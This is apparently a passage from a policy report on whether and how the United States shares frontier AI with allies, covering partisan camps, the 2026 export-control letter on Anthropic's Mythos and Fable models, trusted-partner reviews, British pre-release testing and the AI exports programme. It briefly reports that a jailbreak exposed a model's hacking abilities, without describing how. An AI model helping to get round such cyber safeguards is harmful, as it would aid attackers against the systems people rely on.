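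Liberal internationalists, who value alliances and international rules for their own sake, are the Democrats most likely to accept some shared control. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The agreement would cover how countries develop, test and use the models, so it would presumably bind American companies too. Senators who accept such limits can't easily object in principle to an AI agreement with Japan.

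She could still object to what the United States would have to give up. In an agreement with China, the United States accepts limits and gets Chinese limits in return. Japan is not racing to build a dangerous rival to American AI, so it has less restraint to offer. Agreeing on common standards also concedes much less than giving another country a vote on whether an American company may deploy a model.

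Progressive restrainers oppose military intervention for different reasons from Rand Paul's, and tend to distrust the Pentagon. At the March hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Colby at length about the war with Iran. Someone with her concerns might reject Belfield's partnership because the national security community would run its security, even if every ally liked it. But progressive restrainers might support an agreement that kept AGI out of military use, and could see allied governments as useful partners in enforcing it.

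Some Democrats distrust AI companies more than they distrust allies. Warren, a longstanding critic of large technology companies, is also in this group. For these Democrats, a foreign regulator with some power over OpenAI or Google could be an advantage. They would seriously object to Bostrom's plan, because its promises against nationalisation and punitive taxes would protect the companies from the politicians who most want to restrain them. That objection would remain even if Canadian pension funds became shareholders.

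Hostility to China can hide these differences, because Democrats can agree that China should not get the best American technology without agreeing on whether Europe should. In September 2026, Warren, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, during a debate over AI export controls described in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

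### The technology investors around Trump

The investors, executives and officials who have shaped much of Trump's AI policy fall outside Ruge and Shapiro's camps. They want the rest of the world to use American AI. An OpenAI official who had worked closely with the administration told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the administration was making sure the world would build on "U.S.-led AI rails". It was also using foreign interest in American AI to attract investment in US data centres.

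Restrainers and prioritizers both start from military burdens, while the technology group starts from market share. To that group, it matters little whether a customer spends 2% or 5% of GDP on defence if the customer would otherwise buy Chinese models. By this reasoning, Saudi Arabia, which has a great deal of money but no treaty alliance with the United States, may be a better partner than Denmark.

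The technology group has also accepted sharing some of the gains with foreign investors, which America First politicians could be expected to resist. The group invites foreign investment, and a foreign fund that pays for part of an American data centre will normally want a return. This is easier to defend than a gift to allied treasuries, because the investors take a risk and the data centre is in the United States. Allies therefore have good reason to present a claim on profits as an investment, although investing gives them no say over the models.

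Technology executives can sometimes stop a policy they dislike. In May 2026, Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity with technology and AI chief executives present, but a top adviser and some technology executives objected. The plan fell apart hours before the signing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). But the companies don't always win. Three weeks later, the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models.

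Their position inside the administration is also unstable. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's leading AI adviser, moved to an outside science council in 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were fighting over who should run the response to powerful AI models. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, finds apparent disagreements over how to engage foreign partners between, and even within, the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House science office. Allies could therefore get conflicting answers even from officials who are neither restrainers nor primacists.

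The voters who elected Trump may push policy in another direction. A December 2025 edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Trump won with working-class support but has surrounded himself with technology billionaires. If those voters turn against the AI companies, a Republican candidate might attack foreign investment in those companies as another way the elite sells out Americans. Some Republican lawmakers had already split with the White House's technology advisers over the GAIN AI Act, a bill about who gets American chips first.

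### Where the camps fail to predict

Colby is a good test of what Ruge and Shapiro expected from prioritizers, because he is one of their leading examples. They expected prioritizers to put heavy pressure on Iran but stop short of military force, and to rely on regional powers to keep the Middle East stable. In March 2026, Colby publicly defended an American military campaign against Iran. He said it was consistent with his strategy, because its aims were limited and the strategy called for giving the president the means to strike anywhere. When an audience member at CFR asked how he felt about the campaign, given his history of restraint, Colby replied, "I sometimes am described as a restrainer," and added, "I don't see it in the mirror." He preferred the label "flexible realist".

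Colby may have disliked the campaign and defended it because that was his job, but the result for an ally is the same. An official who privately favours sharing AI with Japan will also defend a president's decision not to share it.

Colby's tone on China doesn't fit the prioritizer label well either, since prioritizers are supposed to be hawks on China. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, opened the March hearing by calling China "the enemy it clearly is", but Colby said the United States did not want to strangle China or change its form of government (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). He still wanted enough military power to stop Chinese aggression, which is the core of his doctrine. But if an administration wants friendlier relations with Beijing, an ally may gain less by helping against China than a prioritizer's writings suggest.

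Senators do not always vote as their camp's doctrine would predict. Ruge and Shapiro describe restrainers as the camp most sceptical of NATO, but when the Senate voted on admitting Finland and Sweden in August 2022, neither Paul nor Lee, both restrainers, voted no. Paul voted "present", and Lee did not oppose the treaty. Hawley, a prioritizer, cast the only no vote, which fits his view that America was overstretched and should concentrate on Asia.

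The June 2026 restrictions are the most relevant failure. Seven months earlier, the White House had offered to share technology with allies that did more for their own defence and matched American export controls. A prioritizer who believed in that bargain would have exempted at least a few model allies. Instead, the government barred "any foreign national" from the AI models, inside or outside the United States, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Israelis and Poles were treated the same as other foreigners. A defender could say this was an emergency measure, and Washington did lift it by the end of the month. But frontier AI is likely to produce more emergencies, and allies will want to know whether the United States will keep to the bargain when they happen.

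One reason for these failures is that Trump doesn't belong to a camp. Ruge and Shapiro acknowledged in 2022 that his inconsistencies allow each camp "to imagine he might be a member". *Mapping Ideological Tendencies Within the Republican Party* (2026), from the French research institute IRIS, divides the party differently, into neo-reaction, authoritarian libertarianism, post-liberalism and Christian conservatism, with blurred and shifting boundaries. That scheme may describe some technology investors better, but it has no obvious implication for whether Britain should get a model before release.

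Doctrine is still useful for predicting which arguments an official will accept. An ally talking to Colby should point to its defence budget and export controls, while one talking to a technology investor should offer customers and money. Doctrine is much less useful for predicting a decision that a president makes in a few days after hearing from the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and several chief executives. Congress moves more slowly and its members have to answer for their votes, so doctrine may be a better guide there than in the White House.

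## How the White House handled allied access to frontier models in 2026

Between June and October 2026, the Trump administration had to decide several times whether allies could use the newest American models. These decisions are the most direct evidence of how Washington handles such requests, because they involved real models and governments that wanted them.

### The letter that shut off Anthropic's models

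In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws in software, which can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. In June the company offered the public a version called Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and that Anthropic gave it to fewer customers.

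On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable became public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that exposed the model's hacking abilities. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, apparently helped to trigger the letter.

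Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. In it, the Commerce Department tells a single company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement binds that company at once, while competitors with similar products can carry on as before. Normally, the department publishes a rule listing the controlled goods and the countries concerned, and every exporter has to follow it. The letter is useful in an emergency because officials don't have to write a general rule or consult the public, but it also makes it easy to single out one firm.

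Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about that risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using it to justify controls on all foreigners. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended before July, so the courts may never rule on them.

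The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everybody. It had to exclude foreign nationals living in the United States, including its own employees, and it could not tell a user's citizenship from a login. Many people also use a model indirectly. If an American retailer has built Fable into its sales software, Anthropic may be making an unlicensed export whenever a Mexican employee in Texas asks that software a question. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. Allies therefore lost the best models for a while, as did most Americans, but they kept access to other American AI, including Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

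### Britain's request at the G7 summit

The licence requirement fell short of a ban because Commerce could grant licences, and the department could have approved British or Japanese government agencies the next morning. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, a few days later, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption to restore access for British citizens and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" and said, "It's America making sure the technology is protected," according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

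The official's objection to Starmer's actual request had some merit. If users can get around Fable's safeguards, exempting the whole British public would give access to a large number of unvetted people, some of them perhaps working for Russia or China. The objection is much weaker against a narrow exemption. Britain's intelligence agencies have handled American secrets for decades, and a few vetted British banks would hardly have been a bigger risk than the same number of American ones.

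Diplomats in Evian were already discussing a possible narrower scheme that would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, according to three diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Several delegates raised it with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner. One source said the partners "could be countries or companies".

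That choice would matter a lot to an ally such as Japan. If the country itself were a trusted partner, its government could perhaps decide which Japanese banks and ministries got the model. If only companies could qualify, the US government would decide on each one, and the Japanese government might have no part in it.

Washington adopted a trusted-partner scheme on 26 June, but the first beneficiaries were American. In a second letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, so access now depended on a user's employer rather than citizenship. A French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but an equally qualified engineer at a power company in France could not.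 The inclusion of foreign employees weakens the official's claim that exceptions were illogical, since Commerce had made some for foreigners within ten days.

Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. They had lasted 18 days. By then some allies were talking more seriously about building their own AI. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Associated Press, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026).

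### Who counts as a trusted partner

The phrase "trusted partners" comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review for what it calls "covered frontier models". It works as follows:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
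- A developer that volunteers gives federal agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

The order doesn't mention allies or foreign governments. Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. That wording doesn't exclude allies, because a British power grid is critical infrastructure too. But Trump listed rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators who should get help with cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as its example of a trusted partner.

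Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised the government to require a licence for releasing new models. The letter to Anthropic did not strictly break that promise, since Lutnick relied on export law rather than the order. But developers had seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government disliked. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said that the administration had asked for it. The administration approved a broad launch around 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

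The order required a detailed framework by 1 August. The White House finished it in early August but decided not to publish it. Sources told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, developers must store a model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit access even for their own employees. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. It remained unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond when reporters asked, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Two months later, Conner still listed sharing with allies as an open question.

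Secrecy makes it difficult for an ally to qualify. If Washington required, say, American-style background checks on everyone who handles a model, Australia could introduce them, but it can't meet a standard that nobody has shown it. (Some allies may have learned the criteria privately.)

The framework could also delay allies' access without excluding them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to public release. If a developer gave the government a model 20 days before launch and American testers had exclusive access for the first 15, British testers would have five days to find dangerous abilities and persuade the company to fix them. If the Americans needed all 20 days, the British would not get access until the public launch.

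### British testers lose early access and regain it

Leading developers had let the UK AI Security Institute test models before release since its creation in 2023, but only voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. The company announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the government to reach more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

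On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

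Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, the institute could presumably use it as an ordinary customer, but it had lost time with the model before release and perhaps the deeper access that testers need. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so the institute could not get access that way.

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first, which Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports, was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The second was that "they're American companies, and this has been our policy with every new frontier ..." The institute had often tested American models before release, so if there was such a policy, it was probably only a few months old or the companies had not always followed it.

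Five days after Politico's report, Trump and executives from six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, and the signatories acknowledge that some of this may eventually belong in law. Mascellino's (2026) account of the terms, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, doesn't mention allies, and no foreign government signed. The accord gave Britain no right to examine anything, though a company might hire a British evaluator.

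Yet by 11 October the administration had dropped its objection to early British testing. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for this behind the scenes, according to the Telegraph's account in Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The Straits Times notes that neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed the change when Reuters asked. The Telegraph described it as permission for developers to share models with the institute, not an order, so Britain still needs the agreement of both a company and the White House.

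The permission covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher. It is unclear how much the companies have shared since then, or whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

At the Paris summit in 2025, Vance made lighter regulation a condition of working with America on AI. Britain regained its access even though Andy Burnham, who had followed Starmer as prime minister, had promised to pursue common international safety standards, and Narayan was about to argue in a speech that frontier developers can't be left to regulate themselves. At least for this modest kind of access, the administration did not insist that an ally agree with it about regulation.

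### Why Washington restricted its allies

Fear of cyberattacks explains much of how the White House handled allied access. Mythos could find serious flaws that nobody knew about, and a company had reported a way to unlock that ability in a product on public sale. Even Conner, a harsh critic, concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. The government also delayed GPT-5.6 for most Americans, which suggests that keeping foreigners out was not its only aim.

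Cyber risk alone doesn't explain why the June letter targeted foreigners, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as well. Part of the reason may be legal, because the tool Commerce had available was export controls, which apply to foreigners. If the president had clearly had the power to suspend a dangerous model for everyone, Commerce might have had no reason to distinguish between Americans and allies.

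The September request is harder to defend on these grounds. The institute's job is to find dangerous abilities, so its results could have helped American companies fix them. Still, someone with early access to a model like Mythos can find flaws in American systems before the owners have repaired them, and each additional holder gives spies another place from which they might steal the model. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies themselves lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping the models from a British government laboratory removes only a small part of the danger.

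A second possibility, which the evidence only partly supports, is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an open letter calling for more regulation, shortly before Fable's release. The dispute may help explain why Anthropic got a binding order while OpenAI got a request. But the complaint that led to the order seems to have come from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to harm it. The September request also covered OpenAI. And a White House official said in June that the solution was "working things through with Dario", which doesn't sound like an attempt to punish the company.

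Haste better explains the breadth of the June controls. According to ChinaTalk, the letter came at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's concerns, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". The government took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company presumably needed to fix the problem. Officials may not have thought about allies in the rush. But they still refused after Starmer raised the matter within days, and there was no similar rush in September.

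The remaining explanation is a preference for serving Americans first, which fits well with the order in which people regained access. American infrastructure operators got Mythos 5 back before any ally did. Mythos 5.1 went to American organisations, with foreign partners to follow. The official who defended the September request described putting Americans first as standing policy. Trump had written in the June order that he would continue "an America First cybersecurity effort".

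Giving Americans priority did not mean excluding allies. Anthropic spoke of adding international partners to Mythos 5.1 with the government's help, and officials said they wanted to secure American systems first and share afterwards. The October reversal also shows that pressure from an ally could overcome the preference for Americans. Most plausibly, the administration was willing to restrict models because of cyber risk, the June letter was so broad because it was written in haste, and allies came last because the administration favored Americans. Anthropic's unpopularity probably made it easier to restrict the models.

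All of this evidence is about access under one administration. Britain asked to use and test models, not to vote on their release or share the profits. The episode is discouraging for shared control, because an administration that hesitates to show Britain a model before release is unlikely to give it a veto over that release. The quick reversals are much weaker grounds for optimism, because Washington gave up very little by letting British testers back in and could exclude them again with another request to the companies.

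### What American critics objected to

The administration's domestic critics mostly complained about presidential power, secrecy and lost business. Conner thinks a president with secret criteria could abuse them against Americans, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Axios similarly complains about a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

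Conner says a secret framework doesn't reassure allies, among others, but he doesn't argue that they deserve a share of American AI. He wants Congress to write public rules for frontier models, with a temporary power to restrict a model, mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Allies would benefit even if no senator cared about them, because they could read the criteria, prepare to meet them and know when a restriction was due to end. But Congress could also write "Americans first" into the criteria, and allies would then not get the models even though they knew the rules.

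The objection most useful to allies comes from people who want to sell them American AI. According to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, the June directive "set fire" to the administration's strategy of getting the world to adopt American AI, pursued through the American AI Exports Program. An Italian hospital choosing between American software and a slightly worse alternative, for example, now has to consider that Washington might suddenly switch off the American product. Administration officials could reply that a stolen or misused Mythos would hurt American exports much more. That reply works best for short emergencies with a clear cause, but the British request in September was not prompted by a reported jailbreak and had no published end date.

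## Selling American AI to allies instead of sharing control

In June 2026, while the Commerce Department was barring foreigners from Fable and Mythos, it was taking applications from companies that wanted government help to sell American AI abroad. The American AI Exports Program is probably the most detailed offer the Trump administration has made to allies on AI. Allies can buy American products with help from American diplomats and lenders, but they get no shares in the developers and no votes on what the developers build. If buying still gives allies most of what they want, American politicians may never have to decide whether to share more.

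### How the exports programme works

Trump created the programme in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, which gave Commerce 90 days to set it up. The department announced the launch on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It first asked industry for information (Pillsbury, 2026) and started taking proposals only in April 2026.

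Companies apply as a consortium and offer a full-stack export package, a bundle of everything a customer needs to run AI. Commerce's call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) requires each package to cover five layers:

- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers and cloud services
- systems for handling and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models
- applications for a particular use, such as healthcare or government administration

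A customer can later buy only some of the layers.

An American company has to lead any consortium that wants to sell a package to foreign buyers, such as hospitals in Portugal, and a foreign company's American subsidiary doesn't count. At least 51% of the value of the hardware should come from manufacturing in the United States. The Commerce Department treats this threshold as a presumption, so it can reject a package that meets it or approve one that falls short. The power to approve such packages is useful because factories in Taiwan make many of the best AI chips.

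The rule for models is stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51% of any company that owns the model, unless the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. A French open-weight model could qualify if an American company adapted, secured and supported it, but a Chinese one could not.

Allied companies can take part in the other layers without any cap on foreign ownership, so a Portuguese firm could write the hospital software. To be the main hardware supplier or provide its own closed model, the firm would need Commerce to make an exception and name it a "National Champion Enterprise". That status applies only in the firm's home country, so a Portuguese developer might supply the model for a package sold in Portugal but not for one sold in Spain.

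The 51% test would also allow foreign investors to hold up to 49% of the company that owns the model. Even Forethought's international AGI project would meet the test's ownership requirement, though it might fail the control requirement because allies could block major decisions.

Most of the official benefits go to the sellers. American diplomats may introduce a chosen consortium to foreign ministries, Commerce may review its export licences sooner, and officials may refer it to government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank. The department promises "one or more" of these when officials think it serves American interests. It doesn't guarantee a loan or a licence, so a Portuguese health minister could choose a package from Washington's list and then find that Commerce won't license the chips for export.

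Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI (Super Intelligence) Exports Program. One package, described in Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), runs on the cloud system of Salesforce, a business software company, and uses Salesforce's models alongside models from other developers. More packages could follow because the programme has no cap. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for single deals without offering all five layers.

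The Commerce Department does not require a package to include a frontier model, so an ally could buy heavily through the programme and still have no model comparable to Mythos.

### What the buyer gets, and who can switch it off

*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (March 2026) promised American AI to "trusted foreign buyers" without explaining which buyers count as trusted. Those buyers get access on whatever terms they negotiate. An ally's companies may also earn money as suppliers, but a purchase gives the ally's government no claim on an American developer's profits. A buyer can write conditions into its contract, such as a requirement that patient records stay in Portugal, but it has no say over what the developer trains next or releases to other customers.

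How much a buyer should worry about losing service depends on where the system runs. The times below are rough estimates, except the first, which is based on the 90 minutes the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June.

| What the buyer relies on | How supply could stop | Time until it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| A model on an American company's servers | The company ends access, or Commerce orders it to | Hours |
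| An American company's data centre in the buyer's country | The company shuts down the service, or Washington orders it to | Hours to days |
| Chips the buyer owns | Washington blocks replacements, parts and software updates | Months to years |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Nobody can recall the copy | It keeps working |

An ally that fears a loss of access like the one Anthropic's foreign customers faced in June could buy its own chips and run open-weight models on them. It would give up some quality, because the leading American developers don't release the weights of their best models. A hospital could also keep a weaker model as a backup, which would have been very useful to those customers.

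Washington can also change the rules for chips not yet delivered. On the day Commerce named the 33 consortia, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The rule is mostly aimed at keeping chips from adversaries, but it may also delay the next order of a company that rents computing to foreign customers, even if that company has done nothing wrong.

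### Biden's list of allies and Trump's individual deals

The Biden administration tried to settle in advance which countries could buy how many chips. Its AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, sorted the world into three groups:

- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, including Poland, Israel and Qatar, faced a national ceiling of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. They could get more if an approved company ran the data centre or if their government signed an agreement with Washington.
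- China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

The rule gave Britain and Japan a published status that applied to the whole country, which the exports programme does not offer. But it was close to an insult to Poland, which ranked below Belgium despite spending a larger share of its GDP on defence than the United States did. An America First politician who wants to reward allies for carrying their share of the burden had good reason to dislike that ranking.

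The US government now negotiates with buyers one at a time. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, which is twice the basic ceiling in Biden's rule even before accounting for today's chips being more powerful than the H100. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate. The department set conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and will keep monitoring Qatar's compliance.

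As part of the exchange, Qatar agreed to a broader economic partnership, which Commerce values at $1.2 trillion or more and which includes investment in the United States. Qatar may also have gained some leverage that the press release doesn't mention, because its police could seize 200,000 American-run chips if Washington ever cut off the country's access to AI.

A rich country willing to invest may therefore do better under Trump than under Biden's rule, while an ally with little to offer except loyalty may do worse. But neither administration shared control. Even the eighteen partners that Biden's rule favoured most got no vote over American AI and no share of the profits. This is modest evidence that resistance to sharing control extends beyond Trump's party.

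### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Pax Silica, the supply-chain effort that the EU and several European governments joined in June 2026, began in December 2025 and covers chip components and energy as well as minerals. On 15 November ten countries went further and signed a declaration in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten in a photo caption, none of them an EU member. The signatories promised to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

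The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI and another on keeping technology secure. An ally could use the adoption group to ask for better access to models. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent.

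Some of that money might build a mine or a factory in an allied country, which would be a gain of a kind. But $250 million is tiny next to the cost of a leading AI project, and it would not give the ally any part of what AI earns. Pax Silica therefore asks allies to help protect the inputs to American AI, while the exports programme sells them the output. Allies that cooperate on minerals may hope to get better terms on models, but neither scheme promises this. (Qatar did get its chips eight days after it signed the declaration, though officials must have been negotiating that deal for much longer.)

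### Is the Genesis Mission closed to allies?

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the Energy Department's programme for using AI in scientific research. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, which are among the most powerful in the world. In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, Sofi (March 2026) argued that Washington had locked out its AUKUS partners, Australia and Britain.

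Sofi's argument begins with AUKUS, whose partners are supposed to develop advanced military technology together. Some of that technology, such as AI that interprets sonar for submarines, needs enormous computing power to train. The Genesis order gives American companies a detailed way to use the government's computers, through contracts for joint research with the national laboratories, but it has one sentence for foreign partners, about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Sofi adds that the first 24 organisations to sign agreements were all American.

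The details are mostly correct. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the only exception to Sofi's claim seems to be Accenture, a consulting firm legally based in Ireland. But the sentence Sofi quotes permits collaboration with foreigners. It leaves the decision to American officials, so an ally has no right to take part, though the wording doesn't exclude Australia.

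The officials soon used this discretion for Japan. In June 2026 Japan became the first international partner in Genesis, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, if its legislature provides the money. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, new materials and laboratories run by robots, with access to American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

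This is much closer to sharing than anything in the exports programme. Japan pays half, its scientists work on the projects, and both sides will presumably use the results. This suggests the administration can accept a partnership with an ally that brings equal money and a world-class computer of its own. But the partnership is about science and gives Japan no say over the companies that build frontier models. Eight days after the announcement, Commerce barred all foreigners, including Japanese citizens, from using Anthropic's best models.

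AUKUS partners have made less progress. In September 2026 Britain and the United States arranged to combine expertise in AI, computing and fusion, according to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026) reports that the Energy Department's plasma physics laboratory at Princeton was one of the signatories. But the laboratory signed only a declaration of intent, and fusion research won't help Australia train a sonar model. Sofi's complaint therefore still holds for defence work, even though Genesis as a whole is no longer closed to allies.

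Sofi wants Congress to require the Energy Department to offer AUKUS partners the same kind of contracts it offers American companies. That would give the partners a legal footing that doesn't depend on an official's discretion. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether an Australian laboratory should compete with an American one for time on a computer that American taxpayers bought.

### The best case for selling

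Officials defend the exports programme mostly by citing its benefits to Americans. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce under secretary William Kimmitt said the programme would support well-paid American jobs and make American technology and standards the basis for the next generation of AI worldwide. In the same announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described these sales as "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world".

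Competition with China strengthens the case for selling American AI abroad. If a Kenyan ministry builds its tax system on Chinese AI, it will probably keep buying Chinese chips and models for years, because switching is expensive. Those purchases also help pay for the next Chinese model. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the United States should export its computing power to the world, except China.

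Selling AI to allies also avoids most of the political obstacles to sharing profits or voting power with them. Some lawmakers object to exports when chips are scarce, which is why they proposed the GAIN AI Act. But senators who vote for exports can point to jobs in their states, and they would have very little to show constituents for giving an ally such as Denmark a veto.

Allies may also gain more from buying than they realise. Suppose a Danish hospital system pays $10 million a year for AI that saves it $50 million, and the service costs the American company $8 million to provide. Denmark's net gain is $40 million a year. The company's profit is $2 million, so a 5% share of it would be worth only $100,000. At these prices, Denmark has far more reason to care about access than about owning part of the company.

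This argument depends on competition between AI companies. Suppose one company has the only AGI and raises the price to $49 million. Denmark then keeps only $1 million of the benefit, while the company's profit rises to $41 million. A 5% share of that profit would be worth about $2 million, twice what Denmark gains as a customer. A profit share would therefore insure Denmark against a monopoly. Selling is a better substitute for sharing gains while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are undercutting each other than it would be if Washington merged them into a single project.

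Selling AI to allies is a poor substitute for sharing control of it, whatever the price. Denmark can refuse to buy a model that it considers dangerous, but it can't stop an American company from building the model or selling it to Sweden. A government that mainly fears losing its hospitals' software can reduce that risk with a good contract and a backup, but being a customer gives no protection against an AGI that nobody can control.

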